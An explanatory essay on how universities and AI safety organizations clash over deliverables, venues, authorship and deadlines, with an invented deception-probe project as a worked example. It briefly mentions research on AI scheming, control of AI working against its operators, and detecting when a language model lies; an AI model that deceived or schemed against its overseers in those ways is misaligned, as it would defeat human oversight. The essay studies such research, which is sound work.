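# Joint research between universities and AI safety organizations: mismatched deliverables and timelines

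## Universities, safety organizations and how each publishes

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the companies that build the systems, and many projects have authors from more than one of these places. Partners can share a research question but differ over the end product, because a university department and a safety nonprofit count different things as finished work.

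Consider a hypothetical but typical project in which four people study whether a language model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. One is a PhD student who needs a paper accepted at a major conference, because her thesis and next job application will depend on a handful of such papers. Another works at a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He wants company safety teams to see the finding while the tested model is still in use, and a clear write-up on a website would be enough. The other two are fellows in a twelve-week training programme, and they want something with their names on it by the final week because they will be looking for work. One set of experiments could serve all four people, but their deliverables (the end products they need to count the project as done) differ.

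### How machine learning publishes

In most academic fields, the most prestigious place to publish is a journal. In computer science, refereed conferences generally rank highest, as *Computer Science Should Stay Young* notes in Communications of the ACM. Machine learning has gone furthest in this direction. Its three leading general conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), each meet once a year and have a fixed submission deadline. Researchers who also publish at computer vision and language conferences face more deadlines. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio wrote that his own group faced a deadline roughly every two months, and described students coming to him two months before one to ask what they could achieve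 in that time.

Submissions to the 2026 NeurIPS main track may have up to nine pages of content, not counting references and appendices (NeurIPS, 2026). Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, so a submission may not identify its authors anywhere, including in accompanying code. The organizers desk-reject papers that break this rule, which means they turn them down without a full review. Authors must enter every author's name by an early deadline for abstracts. After that, they may reorder the names but not add or remove any.

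About three reviewers then read each paper in full, and an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference accepted 5,290, just under a quarter. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts the 2026 total at 30,709. It also describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. So the PhD student in the example can submit good work on time and still have no accepted paper to list.

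If that happens, she tries the next conference. She cannot send the paper to two at once, because conferences forbid dual submission, which means having the same work under review at two archival venues. An archival venue publishes papers as part of a permanent record, and a paper published in one cannot go to another later. Bengio describes a cycle in which people resubmit rejected work to new samples of reviewers until something gets in. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that AI results now often have a useful life of under seven months, while conferences are held once a year, and that a paper rejected once may no longer look new enough for the next committee.

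Growth in submissions has also made the author list important. Conferences increasingly ask for one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer, and some accept only authors whose publication records make them eligible. Arbuzov and colleagues describe ICLR's rule for 2027: an author who has never published at a major venue may submit only one paper that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. Such a rule restricts two unpublished fellows much more than a professor, but a co-author with a qualifying record exempts that paper from the limit.

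Most of this concerns the main track, the part of a conference whose accepted papers enter its proceedings. NeurIPS runs separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks and for position papers, which argue for a view. It also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme, usually lasting a day, with their own organizers and deadlines. In 2025 it had 55 workshops in San Diego and 8 in Mexico City. Chen and colleagues quote NeurIPS's description of workshops as "an informal, dynamic venue for discussion of work in progress". Many are non-archival, meaning that papers presented there don't enter a permanent record, so researchers can submit them to a main track afterwards.

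Journals still play a minor role. The boards of the three conferences have agreed to let researchers with certain papers in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* present them at one of the three, through what NeurIPS calls a journal-to-conference track.

### Preprints

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without seeking it. Machine learning preprints usually go on arXiv, a free online repository. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv has long been the main channel for circulating physics, mathematics and computer science papers before review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, but nobody referees them. Bengio thinks that conferences once existed to spread ideas quickly and that arXiv now does this much better, leaving conferences to select what deserves attention. The NeurIPS template has a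 setting for non-anonymous preprints.

Posting to arXiv became harder during 2026. Until January, a newcomer needed only an email address from a reputable academic or research institution. Since then, Library Learning Space (2026) reports, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. In July, arXiv clarified that authors who leave unchecked language model output in a paper, such as references to works that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. On 1 October, it imposed a new limit on the rate of submission, after receiving 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as in the same month two years before. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit is initially two papers a month, and the blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies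 only to the person who submits, not to every listed author. A mentor who uploads papers for four teams in one month would therefore exceed it, but four fellows could upload one paper each if each can find an endorser.

### Why academics need accepted papers

Although preprints are easy to read, researchers still wait for conferences, mostly for the sake of their careers. Hiring committees and grant panels often have to judge work they have not read, and acceptance at a leading conference shows them that reviewers thought it good. *Why we should turn to journals*, an essay by a computer scientist, concedes that the strongest counterargument is arguably that students need jobs and grants and may not get them without conference papers on their CVs. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* is harsher, describing ICML's whole procedure as a way of approving "papers acceptable to go on one's CV".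 Chen and colleagues report that doctoral students in particular face immense pressure to publish at the top conferences. By their count, output in AI has passed 4.5 papers a year per faculty member, about double the rate of a decade ago, so students are judged against increasingly long publication records.

This evidence is testimony from people inside the system, not a count of who got hired. Formal requirements for a doctorate also vary between departments. But critics and defenders of conferences agree on the incentive to publish in them. Some reformers have urged department chairs and deans to base hiring and promotion on journal papers instead, which would make little sense if conference papers did not already count most.

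### Safety organizations, their funders and their forums

A safety organization here means a nonprofit, institute or programme whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI. Apollo Research and Redwood Research are nonprofits that do technical research; METR, another nonprofit, evaluates the most capable AI models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, American federal agencies have little interest in funding research on alignment (making AI systems act according to human values), so most of these groups rely on private donors. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for tractable causes with a large impact. Transformer reports that one of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Coefficient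 Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Unlike an academic career, a grant from such a donor need not depend on conference acceptances.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies that build AI models have safety teams that do related work. These teams can have access to models and computing power that universities lack. Their deliverable may be an internal report that changes how the company trains or releases a model, even if no one outside the company reads it. When they want to publish, the company may require publication review, a check of the manuscript before release.

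Mentorship programmes bring new people into the field by pairing early-career researchers with an experienced supervisor on a safety project for a fixed period. In summer 2024, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) ran its largest cohort up to that time, with about 90 fellows, 40 mentors and a ten-week research phase in Berkeley. Some programmes also fund an extension phase, in which fellows continue their projects after the main part ends. LASR Labs, in London, runs for 13 weeks. Participants spend the first week weighing up possible projects, then form teams of three or four and write an academic-style paper under a supervisor. The paper may be a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. A LASR team has to finish the paper and send it off, but a PhD student needs a paper to be accepted, which can take most of a year longer.

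Many safety researchers also write for two websites that have no close equivalent in the rest of machine learning. LessWrong is a community forum that grew out of an online movement devoted to reasoning well. The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 and still runs it. This second site is smaller and more selective, and it uses the same software and database. A forum post is an article published on one of these or a similar site without formal peer review. Readers vote and comment, often within hours. The founders meant this system to replace older channels. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), a list of questions and answers, argues that journals and conferences might once have been the best means of discussion, but that immediate publication and ratings by many readers now offer more.

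Posting on LessWrong is easier than posting on the Alignment Forum, where only about 50 to 100 members in 2021 could post and comment directly and promote other people's work to the forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member. Several existing members had to be keen on a person's work, and the recommended way to achieve that was to write good posts on LessWrong. In a thread titled *how does one get invited to the alignment forum*, the person about to take over admissions describes the test as whether they would reliably promote a candidate's comments, and admits that for a time nobody had been actively handling admissions. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* was written by a PhD student in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) who applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing back. The student was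 listed as an author of one post but could not reply to comments on it, though a co-author who was already a member had an account they could use.

Non-members now have a simpler way to publish on the AI Alignment Forum. A post they submit appears on LessWrong immediately, and the forum promises a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Authors can also release one result in two forms, such as a forum post and a paper. Conferences generally allow this practice, called dual publication, but not dual submission.

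### Forms of joint work

Universities and safety organizations work together in four main ways. In co-supervision, a PhD student has one supervisor at the university and another at a safety organization or company. The university awards the degree, so the student's work on the project still has to meet its expectations about papers. The outside supervisor, meanwhile, may have chosen the research question and may be waiting for the answer.

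Academics also mentor in programmes such as LASR, which has drawn supervisors from leading British universities, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. LASR lists one supervisor, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, under both the University of Cambridge and Anthropic. Papers from such programmes can have long author lists. MATS lists fifteen authors for a study from the summer 2024 cohort on image-based attacks against AI models, and sets two of them apart, apparently as its own fellows. The other thirteen had no programme end date to meet, though they may well have had other deadlines.

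In a placement, a student spends some months at a nonprofit or company as an intern or visitor, working on the host's problems with the host's equipment. She then returns to a department that will expect her to have published. The host's confidentiality rules may still apply after she leaves.

The last form is the company-funded university project, in which a company pays for a university group's research or gives the group access to its models. The researchers remain academics and stay on campus, but the agreement may give the company the right to read the manuscript first.

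One project can combine several of these. In the opening example, the nonprofit researcher might co-supervise the PhD student and mentor the two fellows through a programme, with all of them working on the same experiments.

### Four separate questions

When a university and an AI safety organization disagree about publication, the dispute may concern any of four issues, and resolving one does not resolve the others.

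A joint project could produce a nine-page conference paper, a forum post, an internal report, or more than one of these from the same results.

A joint project can have several different deadlines. The fellows' programme ends on one date, the conference deadline falls on another, and the nonprofit would like the result before a newer model replaces the one they tested.

Authorship can be difficult to settle. The university student may need to be first author for her thesis, but the safety organization's fellows may have run most of the experiments. NeurIPS also does not allow teams to add authors after the abstract deadline.

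If a co-author joins from a company, or a company pays for a student's time, someone outside the team may have the right to delay the paper or ask for changes. The other authors may not learn of this until they have a draft ready to post.

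## Papers, forum posts and internal reports as end products

Two partners can agree that a result is ready and still disagree about how to release it, usually as a conference paper, a forum post or an internal report.

| | Conference paper | Forum post | Internal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Machine learning researchers, hiring committees, grant panels | Other safety researchers | Staff of one company or organization |
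| Time before anyone reads it | Three months at the fastest, unless the authors also post a preprint | Minutes | Minutes |
| Who checks it | About three reviewers, who have to read it | Anyone who chooses to comment | Colleagues |
| Citations | Routine | Possible, but fewer | None from outside |
| Career value | High for academic jobs and grants | High among safety researchers, low elsewhere | High with the employer, hard to show to anyone else |
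| Room for unfinished ideas | Little | Plenty | Plenty |

The last column depends mostly on who can read an internal report. A fellow cannot attach a confidential report to a job application, however good the work, but the report can include details that the company would never release.

Academics will cite a preprint as they would a paper, and like a forum post, it comes out without a long wait. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Company teams can also publish less formally on a blog. A reader commenting on Transformer's article was pleased that OpenAI had followed Anthropic in starting one for alignment research, because a blog takes less effort than formal publication.

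### The case against writing papers

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, set off a long argument about these choices with a LessWrong post, *Publish or perish* (2023). The post condenses a few conversations he had with safety researchers who worked outside universities and the big AI companies. He urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. They replied that this would be a lot of work, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pressed them, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. He suggested that they learn or hire someone, but they said they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that funders might have to make their money conditional on "legible outputs", meaning results that outsiders can assess.

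He calls this a stylized account, so it shows which reasons he heard but not how common they were. The two reasons he heard against writing papers are that the readers who matter already know about the work and that writing takes time from research. Others have added that peer review does little to improve research and that advanced AI may arrive too soon for slow publication to matter.

Krueger also suggested a less flattering explanation, that not publishing gives researchers a "moat" around their topic, since newcomers must come to them and nobody more skilled turns up to outdo them. Several commenters rejected this. One pointed out that anybody can follow a link to the Alignment Forum. Another thought the stated reasons were the real ones, though people might exaggerate the downsides of publishing because academic writing is boring. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of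 people's behaviour, not accusing them of planning it. Whatever the motives, the premises can be tested separately.

### Whether the right readers already know

Some results can reach their intended readers without a published paper. The nonprofit researcher in the opening example wants to reach safety teams at a handful of companies, and he can email them. Krueger's objection was about people the researchers don't know, who may have useful expertise and might start working on the problem if they heard of it. He added that mainstream interest in safety was growing.

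AI safety papers have become much more common at major machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place that year.

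The classification also gives some idea of who writes these papers. A second pass searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, mentorship programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved did, or about 16%. The list is fairly generous, since it includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mila, a large academic institute in Quebec. Roughly five in six of those 2026 papers had no detected link to the organizations or funders that safety researchers would usually name.

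That estimate is a little too high. The search covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments, and by the post's own estimate it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would make the linked share perhaps 17 or 18%. The definition of "AI safety" is a bigger source of uncertainty. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, and the line between safety research and, for example, work on factual errors is unclear. Some of the growth may also be a change in vocabulary, if authors have become more likely to mention safety in an abstract.

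The most important limit is that the count leaves out forum posts, reports, workshop papers, preprints and rejected submissions, which according to the post are a large part of safety work. The count of 150 papers therefore doesn't show how much safety organizations produced in 2026, or whether they avoid conferences. An organization could publish forty excellent reports that year and not be counted. The post recommends reading its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. It doesn't score how much each paper would reduce serious risks, because language models judge this badly and people often disagree about it.

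The counts still suggest that someone who follows only the main conferences would have seen very little work described as control or model organisms, although safety organizations take both subjects seriously. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are labelled interpretability and 457 alignment training. Only 9 are labelled control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. Another 5 are labelled model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Each paper received only one label, so some control papers may be among the 53 under monitoring or the 34 under scheming and deception.

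All this weakens the claim that everyone relevant is already in the conversation. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a separate count of safety-related articles, also weakens it, because the largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. But a count of authors doesn't show what they read, and many of them may follow LessWrong closely.

Steven Byrnes made a version of that argument in the comments on *Publish or perish*. He had worked on alignment full-time for two years, much of it on questions about the brain, without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. He wrote posts for neuroscientists in their own vocabulary, emailed them for comments and asked them about their papers. He was confident that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had put the same effort into journal articles. Sometimes he read a published paper closely and talked to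 its author, who told him he might be the first person to read it that closely besides the referees and close collaborators. He said that academics read blog posts too, and that a post without safety jargon could reach as many machine learning researchers as a conference paper would.

Others in the same thread doubted that this works for most people. One told Byrnes that he was unusually proactive and had a PhD, while many safety researchers have neither advantage. Another had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed the author was unknown for a reason, and others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the article was right. A commenter working in mainstream machine learning had hated academic writing as a graduate student but often found LessWrong posts harder to understand than papers. These are anecdotes, like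 Byrnes's, but they describe readers who opened a post and got little from it, a problem that more publicity wouldn't fix.

### Time taken from research

Byrnes's main objection was that publishing would reduce how much research people could do and share. He estimated that for some people and projects, getting the work into a machine learning conference would halve the amount they could work out and explain to other safety researchers, and that the loss would be larger if they began choosing topics that conferences like. He compared them to climate modellers, who he thinks should spend most of their time improving models with other climate modellers, in whatever jargon suits them. Another commenter objected to Krueger's idea about funding, arguing that thousands of people already have to produce legible outputs to get their money and that it wasn't clear what adding another dozen would achieve.

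Byrnes's factor of two is a guess that he applied only to some projects, and nobody in the thread offered a measurement. The effect on topic choice is still a serious worry for a joint project, because a team that has promised a conference paper may drop a question that matters for safety for one that produces a tidy table of results.

The best reply in the thread came from a commenter who writes for both forums and peer-reviewed venues. The commenter argued that most of the benefit of a clear paper goes to other people, so researchers who weigh the effort only against their own benefit will write too few. The commenter also thought that many forum posts were unclear even to their intended readers. Fixing that would be worthwhile anyway, and producing a version that outsiders could use would then take little extra work. People who have never written a peer-reviewed paper may also overestimate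 the effort, since much of it goes into learning how to do it the first time. The commenter conceded that this initial effort might be greater than it seemed to someone who had already learned.

The two camps disagreed less than it seemed, because much of the objection was to submitting to conferences rather than to writing papers. Several commenters recommended posting a preprint without submitting it to a conference. This saves authors months of review and replies to reviewers, but they get less feedback and still have to turn their notes into a paper. In a joint project, a preprint alone may suit everyone except a collaborator who needs a conference acceptance.

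### What peer review adds

Researchers who call conference review a lottery have good evidence. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared individual criticisms from the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a long series of similar reviewers would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. Of the criticisms concrete enough to check, 18.2% were clearly refuted by the submitted paper.

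That last figure may be unreliable because a language model did the checking and used the final version of each paper. If a reviewer complained that an experiment was missing and the authors then added it, the check could count the complaint as false, even though it had improved the paper.

Low overlap between reviewers' complaints makes acceptance less reliable as a verdict on a paper, since another set of reviewers would have had other complaints. It also makes additional readers useful to authors who want to know what is wrong with their work, because a second and third reader will mostly find things the first one missed.

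Peer review does better than chance at deciding which papers to accept, but not by a wide margin. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that two NeurIPS committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, in 2021. One accepted 206 papers and the other 195. If both had picked that many at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. Huang also used public scores and a statistical simulation to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and got 20 to 25%, with no reliable trend over time. The true rate may be a little higher, because when Huang tested the simulation on committees of four, it produced somewhat more agreement than NeurIPS had measured. In the same model, paper quality accounts for between 38% and 58% of the variation in reviewers' scores, depending on the year, and most of the rest is noise.

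There is less evidence about whether review makes the work itself more accurate. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) mentions an experiment, described as contrived and simplified, in which accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after people's solutions to problems were reviewed. Solving set problems is very different from writing a machine learning paper, but the result does suggest that reviewers can catch many errors when there is a right answer.

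Forum readers also evaluate the work. In *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017), Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, described how online discussion filters research. Specialists see all the new work in their own field, and only one of them has to comment on something promising for others to look at it. Outside their own field, readers rely on votes and on the comments of people they trust. Because comments are public, careless critics damage their reputations in a way that anonymous reviewers don't.

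Wei Dai had written that spotting cranks takes little effort, but an academic replied that it takes so much that many academics had given up on open forums. Another participant had published an article after two anonymous reviewers found important flaws in it. The reviewers had to complete a questionnaire and write a couple of pages each, and the participant suspected they would have ignored the article if it had simply appeared online. I don't think this exchange shows whether forum comments or peer reviews are better, since neither side compared them on the same piece of work.

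Unlike a forum, a conference does guarantee about three readers. One well-known LessWrong member admitted in the same discussion that it is discouraging to post something and get no response. Established authors usually attract comments, but a fellow's first post may not.

### Short timelines

Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told the publication Transformer that someone who expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." He didn't say that he agreed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a related point about conferences, comparing three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere.

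Hobbhahn complains about waiting, which a preprint or a post largely avoids. Hilton's imagined researcher objects to writing at all, which is harder to defend. If little time remains, a result is useful only if the people who could act on it understand it soon, so somebody has to write it down for them. A commenter on *Publish or perish* drew this conclusion, writing that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and "now we are out of time so the time is right".

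Short AGI timelines reduce the value of an academic career whose benefits come ten years later. But researchers disagree widely about timelines, and being wrong hurts some of them more than others. If a nonprofit researcher and a student both skip a few papers because they expect AGI by 2028, and it hasn't arrived by 2030, the researcher will probably still have a job, while the student may have no thesis.

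### Rediscovery, trust and careers

Papers are useful even when reviewers are inconsistent, partly because authors must compare their work with what came before. Transformer reports frustration among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. In their view, newcomers to interpretability barely engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. An outsider commenting on *Publish or perish* had seen the same thing on LessWrong, where people were applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new. Another commenter noted that machine learning papers are often careless about earlier work too. But having to write a related-work section gives a student a reason to look for older methods, and a reviewer who knows of one can point it out before publication.

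Outside readers can also question assumptions that everyone on a forum shares. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago. The paper raises the concern that a close-knit group who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The comparison doesn't disprove any particular result about scheming, but it shows why approval from like-minded readers is weak evidence. A university partner who is sceptical of the whole subject may be the most useful critic a safety organization can get.

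Scientists' trust in a piece of work depends partly on where it appears. Krueger has written that some claims popular on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its members as overconfident amateurs, so they may dismiss a careful post there too. Transformer links the public's high confidence in scientists to peer review, credentials and long training, citing a Pew survey. The survey measured confidence but not its causes, so it gives little reason to think that one more conference paper would make the public trust AI safety more.

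Some readers thought that Transformer's criticism was out of date. One claimed that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work that academics find uninteresting. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* only partly supports this claim. MATS ranks first in the paper's table of organizations, but with 48 papers over all years, while its summer 2024 cohort alone had about 90 fellows. The claim could still be true, because several fellows can share a paper and the count excludes many conferences. Its second half matters more for joint research. If academic reviewers can find good safety work uninteresting, rejection may be weak evidence about the work's value to the safety organization, but it still leaves the junior co-author with a rejected paper.

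Junior researchers also have the most to lose from publishing a result only as a post. A commenter on *Publish or perish* who was scathing about academic publishing still warned that people who don't publish are shut out of jobs, funding and conferences, and that scientists won't read their work. Another warned that someone who writes an idea up only on LessWrong will get fewer citations and less recognition, and may see others take the credit. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, an academic distinguished fame from "academic kudos", which people earn mainly through formal publication. He thought a bestselling book would bring its author little academic kudos.

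Posts can still matter more than papers in the long run. Commenters on Krueger's post argued about the economist Robin Hanson, who has about 100 academic publications and some 3,000 blog posts. One of them, who had read Hanson for almost twenty years, thought the posts had clearly influenced more people, few of whom could name any of his papers. Hanson has criticized independent scholars for relying on informal conversation and a small circle of enthusiasts, which he says makes their work less lasting. But he has written both papers and posts, so his career is a poor guide for someone choosing between them.

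### One decision, different costs

The nonprofit researcher in the opening example has a job and knows most of his intended readers by name. A clear post sent directly to the company teams gives him nearly everything he wants. Several more weeks of writing would mostly benefit other people, and Byrnes's argument about lost research time fully applies to him.

It applies much less to the PhD student, because writing papers is part of the job she is training for. If the team publishes a post and moves on, she may have spent months on work that her thesis committee will hardly count. Whether the fellows need a paper depends on what they do next. A safety nonprofit may well read their post before an interview, but a doctoral programme is more likely to look for a paper.

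Insisting on a paper can also be unfair to the nonprofit researcher, who may have to answer reviewers months after his organization has moved to a newer model. If he refuses, the student must defend an evaluation the researcher designed, perhaps without access to the system they tested.

Byrnes found his own decision easy because he had a doctorate and an audience, and nothing he wanted to share would have suited a machine learning conference. He declined to recommend the same choice to others. In a joint project, a senior partner with good reasons to stop at a post can't assume that a junior co-author shares them, and the junior co-author may be reluctant to say that they don't.

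## Deciding what result a joint project must produce

Partners often don't discover that they wanted different things until someone circulates a draft. By then the team has already chosen its question, models and experiments, and those choices suit some deliverables better than others. Scoping a project means deciding in advance what question to answer, what evidence that requires and when to stop. Scoping is also the easiest time for a student to say that she needs a paper, because nobody has done any work yet that would have to be redone.

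The amount of evidence a project needs depends on what its result is for. A publishable claim must be new to the field and have enough evidence to persuade a sceptical stranger. A decision-relevant answer lets a particular person or organization decide whether to do something, such as rely on a certain safety test, and may interest nobody else. An exploratory finding is an observation that raises a question but does not answer it.

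Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, sorts claims by strength in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Researchers can claim that something happens in at least one case, that it happens across a wide range of settings, or that a method is best for one narrow purpose. One good example can be enough for a paper, but a company deciding whether to worry about a behaviour usually also needs to know how often it occurs.

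### An invented example: a probe for deception

The following project, including its figures and costs, is invented. The PhD student, the nonprofit researcher and the two fellows from the opening example want to detect when a language model is lying. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its words. Five weeks into the fellows' twelve-week programme, the probe correctly classifies 94% of honest answers and 94% of deceptive ones from two small models.

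| Possible next step | Who would want it | What the team would learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines: compare the probe with simpler methods, such as a classifier that sees only the text | Conference reviewer | Whether looking inside the model helps | 1 week |
| More models: repeat the test on three larger models from other developers | Conference reviewer | Whether the result holds beyond the first two models | 2 weeks |
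| Ablations: change or remove one part of the method at a time | Conference reviewer | Whether the probe detects deception or something that accompanies it, such as an evasive tone | 1 week |
| Write the conference paper | PhD student | Where the argument has gaps | 4 weeks |
| Test the current frontier model | Nonprofit | Whether anyone should use the probe now | 3 weeks, plus any wait for access |
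| Drop the question and write a short note | Nonprofit, if the probe looks unpromising | Nothing new, but the team can start something else | 1 week |

The paper would take eight more weeks if the team did everything in sequence, but the fellows have only seven weeks left. The team could save time by writing while experiments run, but it can't safely postpone the experiments until a reviewer asks for them. NeurIPS lets authors describe new results when they reply to reviews, but they can't revise the paper then, and the original submission remains the basis for the decision. The NeurIPS scoring guide lists limited evaluation as a possible reason for both a borderline accept and a borderline reject, and reviewers could easily make that criticism of results from two small models. The conference does tell area chairs to distinguish a missing critical baseline from unreasonable requests for more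 experiments.

The nonprofit researcher has a different problem with the 94%. Suppose a company runs the probe on 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. It would catch 94 of those but also flag 5,994 honest answers, so only about one in 65 flagged answers would be deceptive. The 94% could be an interesting scientific result, but the probe would work poorly as an alarm.

Testing the frontier model could produce the opposite mismatch. The probe needs the model's internal activity, which outside users of a closed model can't access, so the team would need a company's help or have to settle for the strongest model with public weights. If a quick test then showed that the probe missed half the lies, the nonprofit could decide not to recommend it, but a reviewer would see only a small test on one model, with no explanation of why the probe failed.

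One of the fellows might also notice that the probe reacts when a model plays a fictional character who lies. This exploratory finding could make a useful forum post and might become the next project, but it doesn't give the student a finished paper or the company an answer.

The baselines are the best place to start because both partners need them. If a classifier that sees only the text does as well as the probe, the nonprofit has little reason to pursue the probe, and the student has learned after one week that her paper is at risk. Larger open models would also help both partners. The ablations matter more to the student, although the nonprofit would want them if it planned to rely on the probe.

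A usable scope for this project might be to test whether the probe beats a text classifier on larger models while flagging fewer than one in a thousand honest answers. The team would name the models, agree on who would finish the paper after the fellows left, and stop running new experiments at the end of week eight regardless of the results.

### How LASR Labs and MATS scope projects

LASR Labs decides before anyone applies that every team will write a paper. It contrasts this with programmes built around individual mentorship or "open-ended exploration". In the first week, participants consider projects from a short list, and the organizers use their preferences to match them into teams.

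The organizers argue that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, so choosing the question is itself a research decision. They also say that learning to recognize promising projects often takes many years. Participants have a week, so much of the scoping must happen before they arrive, when someone draws up the list of projects. A university supervisor who needs a conference paper should say so at that stage. After the team has formed, LASR's own requirement is of limited help because a preprint satisfies it.

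MATS leaves the result more open. Most fellows scope an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks, according to MATS (2026), and revise the plan as their questions become sharper. The twelve-week phase has two milestones, traditionally a written plan and a symposium presentation. MATS's *Winter 2026* page puts the plan midway through the programme, so a team can be well into its experiments before it has to commit to a plan in writing.

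The instructions in MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) called for two to five pages, an estimated five to eight hours of work. Fellows had to describe a threat model (an account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm), explain how the project might reduce that risk, and outline their activities and outputs. Graders gave up to 20 points for the threat model and up to 40 for each of the other two parts. An output could be a paper, a forum post, a policy memo or a talk, provided it was specific. Graders also considered whether the work would yield enough information to judge the project's success, and how the timeline might change if the planned activities failed.

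Those are good scoping questions, but they come from a funder's point of view. MATS modelled the plan on its idea of an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety research. The rubric's closest criterion to originality is whether the proposed approach is neglected. A fellow could get full marks for a plan to test something important with a method that conference reviewers would consider old.

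MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan scores with mentors' evaluations in three successive cohorts of roughly 70 to 100 fellows. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations between plan scores and whether fellows later published were close to zero in all three cohorts. The scores may reflect something that mentors don't rate, such as a project's likely effect on AI risk, or they may be mostly noise. MATS still considers the plan worth keeping as a "forcing function" that makes fellows think the project through. The figures can't confirm that benefit, because they don't compare fellows who wrote a plan with fellows who didn't.

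MATS mentors also differ in how much they decide in advance. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows in a stream with Anthropic mentors hear project pitches, may pitch their own, and are then matched to projects and mentors. Afterwards, they often receive funding and continued mentorship to complete the work, which usually leads to a paper on which they are first or co-first author. A university collaborator would therefore learn more by asking the mentor what a project is for than by knowing that it belongs to MATS.

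### When to stop exploring and write

Some projects can't begin with a precise question. Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* describes four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses, and distilling the findings into claims that other people can check. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. During exploration, they should keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. They can move on to testing when they can write down a hypothesis and have some idea of what evidence would show whether it is true.

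Distillation begins when the researchers are fairly convinced of their answer. Persuading a sceptic takes more, including strong baselines and statistical checks, so they will probably need further experiments. Writing also makes them notice holes in the argument, which they need time to fill. Nanda therefore usually recommends that the people he supervises start this stage a month before a conference deadline.

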